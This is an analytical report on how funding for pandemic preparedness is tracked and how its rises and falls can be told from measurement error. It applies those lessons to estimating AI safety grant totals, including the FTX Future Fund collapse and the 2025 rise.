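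A program then searched the project text for terms linked to 19 "core capacities", the abilities that WHO's country reviews assess, such as laboratory testing and disease surveillance. Many of the terms are parts of words, so "surveil" matches both "surveillance" and "surveilling". One term for the preparedness capacity is "plan". Family planning is one of the twenty sectors, and if the program matched "plan" inside longer words, it would have labelled family planning projects as pandemic preparedness. Staff checked these labels by hand for projects with payments above $100 million, so errors in smaller projects could have remained.

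The tracker counts only cash that has been paid, not commitments or in-kind support. IHME's *Our approach* includes in-kind resources in health aid. The tracker also doesn't adjust for inflation. The two systems would therefore give different totals for the same year even without errors.

When two sources described the same payment, the Georgetown team kept the fuller or more recent record. For the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, the team had a list of donors' payments from May 2020 and an annual report for the whole year. If a donor had $60 million in the list and $100 million in the report, the team added only the $40 million difference to avoid counting the $60 million twice.

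Publishing the rules lets outsiders find mistakes in them. The appendix gives code 12240 to both basic nutrition and basic health infrastructure. It also describes the search for outbreak names as case sensitive but lists "ebola" and "zika" in lower case, so the search would miss almost every title that capitalizes them. These are probably errors in the documentation, since the team also describes checking the Ebola projects it found, but anyone reproducing the totals would have to ask the team which codes and search terms it used.

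### One project, from report to total

An invented grant shows how the Georgetown rules work. In 2015 a government promises WHO $12 million for a project called "Laboratory training after Ebola in Sierra Leone". It reports the project to IATI under code 12250 and pays in four instalments.

The tracker uses individual payments instead of the $12 million commitment. A payment counts as outbreak response if the project's title names the disease and the payment falls within the years set for that emergency. For Ebola in West Africa, those years are 2014 to 2016.

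| Year | Paid | How the tracker counts it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3 million | Ebola response |
| 2016 | $4 million | Ebola response |
| 2017 | $3 million | Capacity building |
| 2018 | $2 million | Capacity building, after a manual check |

The 2017 payment falls outside the emergency, so it can count only as capacity building, by matching the search terms "lab" and "train". The 2018 payment needs a manual check because its date falls within a different Ebola emergency, which lasted from 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A reviewer should notice that the money went to Sierra Leone. The published totals then include $7 million of response and $5 million of capacity building, which appears to begin in 2017 even though the trainers had done the same work since 2015.

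WHO might also publish the project in IATI as its own activity. The tracker could then count the money twice unless someone noticed the duplicate, and the team promised to search manually for duplicates only above $100 million. IHME would count the $12 million once, with the government as source and WHO as channel. A count based only on purpose codes would classify the whole project as infectious disease control.

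### Research funding and US budget lines

Aid records miss most research on new vaccines and drugs, much of which takes place in rich countries. The G-FINDER survey covers part of this gap. Policy Cures Research, a nonprofit now called Impact Global Health, has run it every year since the late 2000s. The survey first covered neglected diseases and later also included emerging ones such as Ebola. The nonprofit asks public funders, foundations and companies what they paid for research on listed diseases during the year. It also asks organisations that receive money and pass it on, so it can match their reports with the funders' and count each payment once.

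The G-FINDER survey is voluntary, so its total can fall when a large company doesn't respond one year, even if nobody has cut research. It is probably the best model for an AI safety count because it covers the same mix of foundations, governments and private companies. Its list of diseases and products also makes it much clearer which spending counts than a general question about "preparedness" would.

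The most consistent records of preparedness spending inside the United States are two lines in the federal budget. The Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme funds state and local health departments, and the Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. Both date from 2002, and Congress sets an amount for each every year, so a researcher can build a long series without classifying thousands of projects.

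The two budget lines still need careful interpretation. Congress usually pays for a crisis through separate emergency laws, which a search of the regular budget would miss. The hospital programme has also moved between agencies. The lines cover all kinds of emergencies, including hurricanes and chemical accidents, but they exclude much of the spending on pandemics because they leave out vaccine research and stockpiles.

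Researchers at what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security used to publish a fuller tally almost every year. They read the budgets of all the relevant agencies and added up the funding for biodefense (protection against biological attacks) and, later, for health security more broadly. They separated programmes devoted only to biodefense from those that also had other uses, and the second group received most of the money.

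### Preparing, responding and running a health system

The hardest decision in every system is whether to count money as preparedness for a future outbreak or response to a current one. For example, a laboratory built during an epidemic may test samples for the next twenty years. Georgetown counts money as response if it directly supported operations in a WHO-declared emergency, and excludes long-term recovery. IHME uses keywords to separate the two.

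Misclassifying a small share of pandemic response spending can greatly change the preparedness total. Apeagyei, Dieleman and colleagues (2023), in *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, found that in 2020 and 2021, $1.8 billion of aid went to preparedness and $37.8 billion to the health response to COVID-19. If 5 per cent of the response money had paid for lasting preparedness, the preparedness figure would double.

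Ordinary health spending is also hard to classify. Nurses, clinics and data systems matter in a pandemic, but countries would need them anyway. The World Bank's Health Security Financing Assessment Tool, a survey for governments, counts all spending on activities specific to health security, such as specialised laboratories. For activities that also serve other purposes, such as training health workers, it counts a share chosen by experts. This has the same weakness as counting a percentage of academic AI research.

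### What countries spend at home

Few low- and lower-middle-income countries know how much they spend on pandemic preparedness. In *Estimating country-level spending on pandemic preparedness*, Chawla and Schmunis (2024) say this is because countries have no settled definition of preparedness and most have no budget category for it. Chawla and Schmunis suggest adding preparedness codes to government budgets, surveying the departments involved, or extracting the figures from national health accounts, which more than 100 countries already use to record health spending by type of service.

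Budget codes would give the most detail but require new systems and trained staff. Surveys can be tailored to the exact information needed, but they are expensive and depend on what officials know. Vietnam, Pakistan and Indonesia have used the World Bank's survey tool. Health accounts are the cheapest option, and researchers can also use them to track spending in earlier years.

To test the health accounts, Chawla and Schmunis compared them with existing preparedness estimates for those three countries and Bangladesh. About 60–70 per cent of spending under headings such as immunisation and surveillance matched preparedness activities, compared with 10–12 per cent of spending on governance and administration and less than 2 per cent of all other spending. These shares could produce a rough national total but not a detailed one, because many countries combine surveillance with other items and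 health accounts leave out animal health.

National figures also arrive late. When the Center for Global Development (CGD) compiled a table, WHO's database of national health spending went up to 2023, and its next update was due in December 2025. WHO's collection of health budgets went up to 2021.

Because they lacked national figures, WHO and the World Bank assumed that governments spend 1–3 per cent of their health budgets on preparedness. For high-income countries, 3 per cent comes to about $105 per person. OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities* estimates that member countries spent an average of $101 per person in 2023, which is close to the top of that range. But the OECD figure includes some immunisation programmes, and a rich country's share may not apply to low-income countries, where 1–3 per cent comes to only 10 to 30 cents per person.

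### The $31.1 billion benchmark

People who track pandemic preparedness spending can compare it with a published estimate of what is needed. The WHO and the World Bank estimate the need at $31.1 billion a year, of which $26.4 billion is for work within low- and middle-income countries and $4.7 billion is for regional and global work such as shared surveillance. They started from earlier cost studies, listed the functions a good system would have, and estimated the cost of each.

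Some of those cost estimates are based on very little evidence. The estimate for strengthening health systems, $5.4 billion a year, comes from scaling the results of a survey of health facilities in Kenya to other countries by population. One for emergency operations starts from the US Public Health Emergency Preparedness budget of $675 million in 2020, or about $2 per American. *How feasible is it to mobilize $31 billion a year* (Shahid, Schäferhoff and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier estimates of the total need ranged from $1.6 billion to $43 billion, depending on the method and on which activities and countries they included.

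The estimate of the gap between need and current funding is weaker still. The WHO and World Bank put the gap at $10.5 billion a year, assuming that governments already spend 3 per cent of their health budgets on preparedness. Using 1 per cent, the bottom of their range, raises it to $12.8 billion. The paper also miscalculates current aid from individual governments. It takes 5–10 per cent of $22.4 billion and gets $0.8–1.6 billion, but the correct answer is $1.1–2.2 billion. It then uses $1 billion, partly because another method gave about that much.

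Shahid and colleagues reject the $10.5 billion and put the gap nearer $15.5 billion. Their figure is the sum of $4.7 billion for global work, all $2.7 billion that low-income countries need and 60 per cent of the $13.5 billion that lower-middle-income countries need. It includes what donors already give, so it isn't a direct replacement for the $10.5 billion. They also calculate that low-income governments would have to spend 37 per cent of their health budgets on preparedness to meet the target on their own, which shows that a stated need can be far from a realistic budget.

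Comparing spending with even a rough estimate of need shows how much is unfunded, which spending figures alone can't show. If spending doubles from 2 to 4 per cent of the need, most of the need is still unfunded. The spending and the estimate have to cover the same period. Apeagyei and colleagues report that preparedness aid in 2020 and 2021 was 12.2 per cent of the target recommended by a G20 panel, and that COVID-19 response aid was 252.2 per cent. Both percentages imply a target of about $15 billion, which was the panel's figure for one year. If the spending is a two-year total, as it appears to be, the shares should be about 6 and 126 per cent.

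AI safety has no widely accepted estimate of how much spending is needed. Someone could produce one by listing the necessary functions, such as independent testing of every frontier model, and estimating the cost of each. People who disagree about the danger would disagree about the list, so the estimate should be kept separate from the record of actual spending. It should never be used to fill gaps in that record, because a change in opinion about what is necessary would then look like a change in funding.

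Data on international aid for pandemic preparedness are much better than data on AI safety funding, but figures for domestic preparedness spending are often as uncertain as outside estimates of AI companies' safety budgets.

| | Pandemic preparedness | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Main donor governments must report aid; IATI and G-FINDER are voluntary | No general duty; US foundations list grants on tax returns |
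| Standard codes | Purpose codes for health aid, but none for preparedness | None; each funder uses its own categories |
| Published method | IHME and Georgetown publish detailed rules | Varies by compiler; some estimates come with only short notes |
| Removal of transfers | IHME counts transfers once; Georgetown removes the duplicates it finds | Partial; recent tables leave some overlaps in |
| Revision policy | IHME restates its whole series in each report; Georgetown has stopped updating | No common policy; funders can change old entries at any time |
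| Delay | Up to about two years for full aid records, often longer for national spending | Usually months for public grants; company spending may never appear |
| Stated need | $31.1 billion a year, with disputed assumptions | No widely accepted figure |

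## What the pandemic records show about rises and falls

"Panic and neglect" predicts that preparedness money will rise during an outbreak and then drop back. Funding for research on single diseases and funding for emergency aid both follow this pattern. But in 2021, aid for preparedness fell only part of the way back to its earlier level, and the main US budget line for local health departments barely changed in response to COVID-19. The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 differ from these falls because donors cut many kinds of aid at once.

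### Research on Ebola and other emerging diseases

Before the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, funders spent a little over $10 million a year on Ebola research, according to Infection Control Today's *New funding for Ebola hides ongoing decline, report finds*. G-FINDER, the yearly survey of research funders, recorded $178 million for 2014 and $594 million for 2015. Gavi's *Keep focus on emerging infections, Disease X* reports that funding was around $360 million a year by 2018. That was about two-fifths below the 2015 peak, but still more than thirty times the level before the epidemic.

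That doesn't prove funding had settled at a higher level. Policy Cures Research's *Amidst COVID-19, Disease X looms and more cross-cutting R&D funds needed* (2020) explains that a new outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo stopped the decline in 2018, so funding stayed up partly because of a second emergency. Funding for Zika research rose even faster, from $6 million in 2015 to $243 million in 2017, and then fell in 2018.

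Total funding for all emerging diseases rose every year, from $178 million in 2014 to $886 million in 2018, according to *US infectious disease funding up fourfold since 2014, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Each new crisis brought in money as interest in the last one faded, and CEPI, a vaccine coalition founded in 2017, added more.

Part of the increase comes from counting more diseases. WHO's *R&D funding flows for neglected diseases (G-FINDER)* notes that Ebola was the only viral haemorrhagic fever the survey covered in 2014, and that Marburg, Lassa and others were added in 2015. Its coronavirus figures start in 2016. The fivefold rise in the total therefore overstates the growth in funding.

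Adding Ebola to the survey's list of neglected diseases hid a small fall in funding for the older ones, such as malaria and tuberculosis. Total funding rose by $150 million in 2014, but IP-Watch's *Report: Ebola distracted global R&D, public funding at low* (2015) shows that Ebola accounted for all of the rise and that funding for the other diseases fell by $14 million. The $150 million is also slightly too high. Ebola was new to the survey that year, so all $165 million of its funding (the figure first published) counted as an increase, although funders had already been spending about $10 million a year on it. The true rise was nearer $140 million.

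The gap widened in 2015. Funding for research on Ebola and related fevers reached $631 million, while funding for research on other neglected diseases fell to just over $3 billion, its lowest total since 2007, according to KFF's *2015 Influx Of Ebola Money Masks Declines In R&D Funding*.

Readers had to wait much longer to see the fall than the rise. The 2014 figures came out in December 2015. Policy Cures Research then left Ebola out of a regular update and saved it for a separate report on emerging diseases. It published that report in September 2020, nearly four years after the decline of 2016.

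### Preparedness aid and COVID-19

IHME's *Investing in Pandemic Preparedness* charts two earlier jumps in international aid for preparedness, in 2010 after the H1N1 influenza pandemic and in 2014–2015 after Ebola. The chart doesn't label the yearly amounts, but later figures help show whether aid returned to its old level.

Donors gave $6.0 billion for preparedness between 2000 and 2021, in 2021 prices. Excluding 2019–2021, the total is about $3.7 billion, or $194 million a year. Donors gave $477 million in 2019, about two and a half times that average. If aid was very low in the early 2000s, the comparison makes 2019 look a little better than it should. Still, preparedness aid was well above its long-run level when COVID-19 arrived, which doesn't fit the usual account of complete neglect after Ebola.

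The next table uses yearly figures from *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also in 2021 prices. The last column is preliminary.

| Type of aid | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | $0.48 billion | $1.05 billion | $0.79 billion |
| COVID-19 health response | none | $16.0 billion | $21.8 billion |
| Both together | $0.48 billion | $17.0 billion | $22.6 billion |

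Preparedness aid fell by 25 per cent in 2021, while the combined total rose by about a third. (The paper gives the fall as 33.4 per cent, which is apparently the difference divided by the 2021 amount instead of the 2020 amount.) Preparedness aid in 2021 was still 65 per cent higher than in 2019.

The combined total also makes the world look better prepared than it was. According to the paper, the $22.6 billion in aid was 150.5 per cent of the extra $15 billion a year that a G20 panel had recommended, but preparedness aid alone was 5 per cent of that target.

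Over a longer period, funding for pandemic response far exceeds funding for preparedness. Donors gave about $6.5 billion for preparedness in the 32 years from 1990 to 2021. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses IHME's data to estimate that COVID-19 health support came to $91.6 billion in four years.

| COVID-19 health aid, in $ billion | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
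| Directly from governments | 7.2 | 13.6 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| Through Gavi, the vaccine alliance | 0.8 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Through WHO | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| All channels | 18.7 | 39.5 | 20.9 | 12.4 |

If preparedness aid had doubled from $0.8 billion in 2021 to $1.6 billion in 2022, the combined total would still have fallen by 44 per cent, and a reader looking only at that total would have wrongly concluded that preparedness was being neglected.

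Pandemic response funding fell by 69 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Some of that fall was inevitable, because countries need fewer emergency vaccines and tests once an emergency eases. Fan and colleagues see the decline as a shift towards long-term recovery, but think the remaining money was too little for that. The 2023 column is preliminary, and some of its zeros may reflect missing reports.

Even the preparedness series includes some response money. IHME's search terms include "outbreak response", and its definition covers protective equipment and extra staff during an outbreak. The 2014–2015 jump may therefore include some emergency funding for Ebola, which would make both the rise and any later fall look larger than the change in preparedness funding.

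### A flat budget beneath the emergency money

The core budget of the US Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme, which funds state and local health departments, grew by about $20 million a year during the pandemic, from 2020 to 2023. Congress gave the programme about $640 million in 2014, $660 million in 2016 and $675 million in both 2019 and 2020, then $695 million in 2021, $715 million in 2022 and $735 million in 2023.

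The programme's budget grew by 9 per cent between 2019 and 2023, but US prices rose by roughly 17 per cent. Its real value therefore fell by about 7 per cent over a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic.

Emergency laws provided far more than the programme's regular budget. In December 2014 Congress approved about $5.4 billion for Ebola at home and abroad, more than eight times the programme's budget that year. Its first COVID-19 law, in March 2020, set aside at least $950 million for state and local health departments. Adding that to the regular $675 million makes local preparedness funding appear to more than double in 2020 and then collapse when the emergency money ran out, although the regular budget had hardly changed.

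An emergency can even reduce the core budget. In 2016, while Congress argued over Zika funding, the federal government moved about $44 million out of the programme to pay for the response.

This budget line did decline over the long term after an earlier alarm. It received about $940 million in 2002, following the anthrax attacks of 2001, and by 2023 its real value had roughly halved. A series starting in 2014 would show only a slowly rising budget.

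### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

International health aid had already lost most of its pandemic increase before the largest cuts began. Healthcare Digital's *Global Health Funding 'Facing Post-Pandemic Challenges'* reports that IHME's 2024 estimates put aid at $64 billion in 2023, well below the peak but still 33 per cent above 2019. That implies about $48 billion for 2019. A year later, IHME put 2024 aid at $49.6 billion, roughly the 2019 amount after inflation, although the 2023 figure could reasonably have suggested that aid was settling at a higher level.

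Aid then fell to $39.1 billion in 2025, according to IHME's *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025). The United States cut its funding by 67 per cent, or more than $9 billion. The World Bank and the Gates Foundation kept theirs fairly constant, and Japan and Australia gave slightly more. IHME forecasts a further decline to $36.2 billion in 2030.

The OECD projects that health aid in 2026 will be 63 per cent below its 2022 peak, at levels last seen in 2008. This series covers aid that governments give directly. Such aid for COVID-19 also peaked in 2022, which helps to explain why the series peaks a year after IHME's. The source of the cuts has changed too. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reports that the UK made the largest cut in 2026.

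Fading interest in pandemics can't explain most of this decline. Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts* reports that total international aid fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, the largest one-year fall on record. Education and food aid also fell.

Zawya's *Spending cuts by G7 test the viability of cooperation* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda were losing almost half their health aid while a new Ebola outbreak spread. Meanwhile, the United States had reportedly sent $370 million in health and humanitarian support to the region and committed another $500 million to the Ebola response. The European Union pledged €493 million. Emergency money was rising while aid for ordinary clinics and laboratories fell, so a combined total would hide part of the cut.

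None of these totals separates preparedness from other health aid, but pandemic spending in poor countries is very exposed to aid cuts. In 2022, low-income countries spent about $3.50 per person on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics, and 78 per cent of it came from abroad, according to the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025). If foreign funding halved and governments didn't replace it, spending would fall to about $2.10 per person.

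### Money approved and money paid

A fall often appears in budgets and plans well before it appears in payments. The OECD already knows that major donors plan cuts until at least 2028, so part of the fall in payments is visible two years ahead. Payments can continue long after the decision to stop. The Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, made COVID-19 money available until the end of 2023, but countries could use it until December 2025.

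In the United States the order was reversed. Common Dreams' *Health Aid Cuts in Secret Trump Deals Will Inflict 'Preventable' Death, Disease* (2026) covers a report that the government was underspending global health funds by billions of dollars, even though Congress had kept them fairly constant. Think Global Health's *One year post-USAID, global health funding stuck in limbo* reports that a bipartisan bill for fiscal year 2026 included $9.4 billion for global health. IHME's estimate of a 67 per cent cut implies that the country provided about half that amount in 2025. The two figures cover different periods and may not include the same programmes, but someone who tracked only congressional appropriations would have missed most of the fall.

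Commitment data would also have been misleading. *Financing the transition* reports that the US government cancelled about four-fifths of some 770 global health awards, leaving $12.7 billion in commitments unpaid. Unless someone corrects the older entries, a commitments series will keep showing that money in the years when the government promised it.

### How far early figures moved

IHME first estimated preparedness aid in 2019 at $374 million, in 2019 prices, and later revised the estimate to $477 million, in 2021 prices. Inflation explains only about $20 million of the increase. Most of the rest probably comes from new search terms, which found projects that the earlier method had missed. Comparing the original 2019 estimate with the later one for 2021 would show preparedness aid more than doubling, while using the revised 2019 estimate gives a rise of 65 per cent.

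The estimate for all health aid in 2019 changed much less, from $40.6 billion in *Health sector spending and spending on HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, and malaria* to $43.1 billion in the later paper. That is an increase of 6 per cent, about the rate of inflation. A small category is more sensitive than the total to a change in search terms, because reclassifying a few projects can change its size by a large percentage.

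The largest revision was to COVID-19 aid for 2021, which rose from $21.8 billion to $39.5 billion. A different price base could account for perhaps $1.5 billion of the increase, and much of the rest seems to be vaccine money. The earlier paper listed the World Bank, the Global Fund and US agencies as the main channels, with US agencies at $2.2 billion. It had therefore probably recorded less than $2.2 billion for Gavi, the vaccine alliance, compared with $8.0 billion in the later data.

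Forecasts of the recent cuts were quicker but were also inaccurate. In 2025 the OECD projected that total aid would fall by 9–17 per cent that year, but its preliminary figures later showed a fall of 23.1 per cent. IHME's estimates of health aid in 2025 differ less. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025) put it at $38.4 billion, as quoted in *Financing fragility and pandemic preparedness in Central Asia*, while IHME's own report put it at $39.1 billion.

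### Where spending settled higher

The table brings the series together. The amounts use different price bases, so readers should compare figures within a row and not between rows.

| Series | Before | Peak | Afterwards | Published evidence of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola research | just over $10 million a year | $594 million (2015) | about $360 million (2018) | by September 2020 |
| All emerging-disease research | $178 million (2014) | still rising in 2018 | $886 million (2018) | none up to 2018 |
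| Preparedness aid | $477 million (2019) | $1,050 million (2020) | $787 million (2021) | 2023 |
| COVID-19 health aid | none | $39.5 billion (2021) | $12.4 billion (2023) | by August 2024 |
| All health aid | about $48 billion (2019) | $80.3 billion (2021) | $39.1 billion (2025) | by May 2024 |
| US local preparedness budget | $675 million (2019) | no clear peak | $735 million (2023) | only after inflation |

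Preparedness aid is the best candidate for a lasting increase, but the evidence ends too early for us to be sure. IHME's *Pandemic preparedness and response*, part of its *Financing Global Health 2023* report, shows that preparedness aid peaked in 2020 at over $1 billion. The OECD found that preparedness funding grew by more than 30 per cent a year from 2019 to 2022, according to the World Economic Forum's *Funding gaps threaten global health security, warns OECD* (2025).

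IHME's figures rise by an average of 28 per cent a year between 2019 and 2021, even though they fell in 2021. An average rate uses only the first and last years, so it can't show a peak between them.

COVID-19 also led to a new institution, the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness in poorer countries. It started in 2022 and raised about $2 billion by the end of 2024, according to The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025). It awarded $855 million over 2023 and 2024, or about $430 million a year, nearly as much as all preparedness aid in 2019. These figures count awards rather than payments, and some of the money may replace aid that donors would have given through other channels. Still, the fund was making large grants for preparedness two years after the peak in COVID-19 aid.

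The fund's future is much less certain. By May 2025 donors had pledged half of the $2 billion it sought for its next two financial years, and two-thirds of those pledges came from the United States.

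## Telling a real rise or fall from an error of measurement

IHME raised its estimate of preparedness aid for 2019 from $374 million to $477 million although donors had given no more money, and records of AI safety funding are usually less complete than IHME's. An estimator can trust a change between two years only if both figures use the same definition, cover the same funders, assign money to years by the same rule and are in constant prices. Late records must also have had time to arrive, and the change must be larger than the likely error.

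Comparing the size of the change with the margin of error comes last because it tests only for random error. The compiled totals rose fivefold from 2024 to 2025, far outside any reasonable margin of error, yet more than half of the increase comes from counting different grants and funders.

### Five ways to get a false trend

A change of definition can make existing funding look new. In June 2025 BlueDot Impact received $25.6 million, and the University of California, Berkeley, received $3.39 million to test AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the Berkeley grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" but BlueDot's under "Global Catastrophic Risks". If an estimator counted only the grants under the AI heading one year and read every grant's description the next, a renewal of BlueDot's grant for the same amount would look like $25.6 million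 of growth.

A changing list of funders can create a false rise or fall. Jacco first concluded that grantmaking linked to effective altruism had fallen steadily since 2022, then withdrew the conclusion after readers supplied figures for more funders and for unpublished grants. These additions made the data for 2024 and 2025 more complete, but earlier years had no matching additions, so the new chart is biased towards showing growth. Jacco warns that the later years are much less comparable with the earlier ones.

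A fixed panel has to keep funders that close, with a zero for each year after they stop giving. Dropping them would hide the losses the series should show. A new funder can be added with zeros for the years before it existed. A funder that gave money in earlier years but has no record of it has to stay out of the comparison.

Many grants last several years, so a funding series can either count each grant in full in the year the funder commits it or spread it over its term. Either method can give a usable series, but switching between them partway through creates a false trend. Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, for example, covered five years. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which McAleese first published in 2023, attributes the wide variation in the funder's yearly totals to large grants like this one.

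Inflation matters most in long comparisons. US prices rose by roughly a third between 2015 and 2025, so an organisation with the same dollar budget in both years could buy about a quarter less in 2025.

Late records can make funding appear to fall in the latest year. A user of the *EA Grants Database*, a website that lists grants from funders linked to effective altruism, found no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although Coefficient's own pages listed newer ones. The site's developer then fixed the fault. *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* showed a drop in 2023, but its author later explained that the data for that year were incomplete. The series that Jacco updated also relied on a GiveWell report that usually comes out in the second half of the following year.

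US foundations' tax returns can arrive as late as November of the following year, so an estimator should wait until then to report a fall. A rise is safer to report early, because late records mostly add grants. Reclassified or cancelled grants can still reduce a total, but rarely by as much as late reporting raises it.

### How large a change has to be

Two figures that pass the other tests can still differ by chance. McAleese's overview estimates that four AI companies spent $32 million on their safety teams, with a range of $19–54 million, which gives some idea of how large these chance errors are. Both ends of the range differ from the estimate by a factor of about 1.7. Errors of this kind multiply, so they are easier to work with as logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

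Suppose the range is a 90 per cent interval, meaning that the true figure has a 90 per cent chance of falling inside it. On a normal curve, such an interval stretches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. The standard deviation of the error on the logarithm, written σ, is therefore:

σ = ln(54 ÷ 19) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.32

Now suppose someone makes a similar estimate for another year. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the difference between the two logarithms has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At the 95 per cent level, the smallest ratio between the two estimates that would show a change is:

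exp(1.96 × σ × √(2(1 − ρ)))

If different people make the two estimates by unrelated methods, ρ is zero and the ratio is about 2.4. If they use the same method and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is about 1.3.

| Correlation of errors | Smallest ratio | Smallest rise | Smallest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 141% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 86% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 32% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 9% | 8% |

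Using the same method for both years measures change more reliably because its errors largely cancel. The company estimate assumes that each employee costs twice their salary. If the right multiplier is 1.6 in both years, both estimates are 25 per cent too high, but the ratio between them is still correct.

Using the same method each time therefore matters more than getting the exact level right. Halving the error while still using unrelated methods lowers the smallest detectable ratio from 2.4 to about 1.55, which is still higher than the 1.3 from using the same method twice with the original error. To reach 1.3 with unrelated methods, each estimate would have to be accurate to within about 18 per cent. Few people could estimate company safety spending that accurately, while reusing last year's method is easy.

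These thresholds assume that the overview's range is a 90 per cent interval, which the overview doesn't specify. If it is an 80 per cent interval, the two ratios rise to about 3.1 and 1.4. The formula also assumes that the errors are normal on the logarithmic scale and equally large in both years. Nobody has measured the correlation, so the value of 0.9 is an illustration. The correlation would be lower if, for example, a company moved its safety staff into product teams between the two counts.

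The range also describes guesses about companies, and good grant records should be more accurate. However, the two published figures for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2024 differ by a factor of more than two and a half, so grant totals can evidently be far off too. The 1.3 is therefore a reasonable substitute until someone measures the error in grant totals directly. Even with that measurement, a test at the 95 per cent level will wrongly indicate a change in about one of every twenty comparisons where nothing has changed.

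### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund distributed money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It started in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. It is the clearest case of a large AI safety funder disappearing, but it is unclear how much the field lost.

McAleese's overview gives two figures for the fund's AI safety grants, about $20 million from February to June and about $32 million from February to August. Both could be right if the fund gave $12 million in the extra weeks, but the overview doesn't reconcile them. Its chart uses grants made before 1 August, because many recipients of later grants had to return the money. According to a news report copied by Longterm Wiki, the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022. That total covers all causes, so using it for AI safety would overstate the loss several times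 over.

ABI (2023), citing Reuters, reported that the collapse left some university researchers without the grants they had been promised, while others tried to repay money before anyone could order them to. The missing grants would appear in a series of commitments but not in a series of payments.

Recipients later returned part of what they had received, including some of the earlier money. In May 2022, well before the August cut-off, GiveWell had directed a $1.5 million grant from FTX to its recommended charities. GiveWell repaid $625,000 in May 2024 from its unrestricted funds, which protected the charities. Their original work went ahead, and the loss fell on whatever those funds would otherwise have paid for. This grant wasn't for AI safety, but the same could happen with an AI safety grant.

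*BERI returns all FTX funds* reports that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research on catastrophic risks, repaid all its FTX money. BeInCrypto's *FTX Fallout Continues* reports that Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million. That sum covers all causes, so an estimator can't simply subtract it from the $32 million.

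Many small recipients probably kept or spent their grants. A comment in *habryka's quick takes* cites a court document saying that suing many of the smaller groups funded through Effective Ventures would have cost more than it was worth. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reports that the time limit for such claims has passed, although one reader thought that people outside the United States might still face a small risk. *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* describes two grants totalling $33,000, four-fifths of which the recipient had spent by November 2022. The best way to record grants and repayments is to keep the original grants in 2022 and enter each repayment as a negative amount in the year the recipient made it.

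Whether the field's total fell in 2023 depends on which funders are counted. The 2022 figures below come from the first edition of McAleese's overview, and the 2023 figures come from its later update.

| AI safety grants | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $46 million |
| SFF | $7 million | $30 million |
| LTFF | about $5 million | $4.3 million |
| The three together | about $85 million | about $80 million |
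| FTX Future Fund | $20 million or $32 million | 0 |
| All four | $105 million or $117 million | about $80 million |

Giving by the three surviving funders fell by about 6 per cent, or 9 per cent after inflation, which is too small a change to mean much. Open Philanthropy made three of the grants listed in the overview, worth $6.5 million together, in November 2022. If it had approved them two months later, giving by the same three funders would have risen by 11 per cent.

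With the Future Fund included, the total fell by 24 per cent using the $20 million figure and by 31 per cent using the $32 million figure. A fall must be about 24 per cent to pass the error test, so the first is borderline and the second passes. Recorded funding therefore probably did fall in 2023, almost entirely because one new funder had gone. Fading concern about AI is a poor explanation, since SFF more than quadrupled its AI safety giving that year.

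The Long-Term Future Fund's decisions offer a check that doesn't depend on the totals. Bergal (2023) wrote in *April 2023* that the fund had raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for long-term projects. The new standard would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year, assuming its scoring had stayed consistent. Applications also rose, from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Grants therefore really did become harder to get, and they would have been harder to get than in 2022 even if the total had stayed flat.

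### The rise of 2025 and 2026

The four funders with comparable figures gave about $245 million in 2024 and $447 million in 2025, a rise of 82 per cent, or about 78 per cent after US inflation. That is a factor of about 1.8, well above the 1.3 needed to show a real rise between estimates made by the same method, but below the 2.4 needed between unrelated estimates. It counts as a real rise only because each funder's two figures follow roughly the same rules.

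The panel's weakest part is its definition, because the SFF and LTFF figures cover all causes, not just AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* could correct SFF's 2025 figure, but there is no matching breakdown for 2024. SFF gave only 8 per cent of the panel's 2025 total, so the correction could hardly change the result.

Coefficient Giving accounts for $183 million of the $202 million increase. Giving by the other three funders grew by about 26 per cent, which is below the threshold, and one of their 2024 figures is approximate. The evidence shows that the largest funder doubled its AI safety giving in 2025, but not that donors in general gave more.

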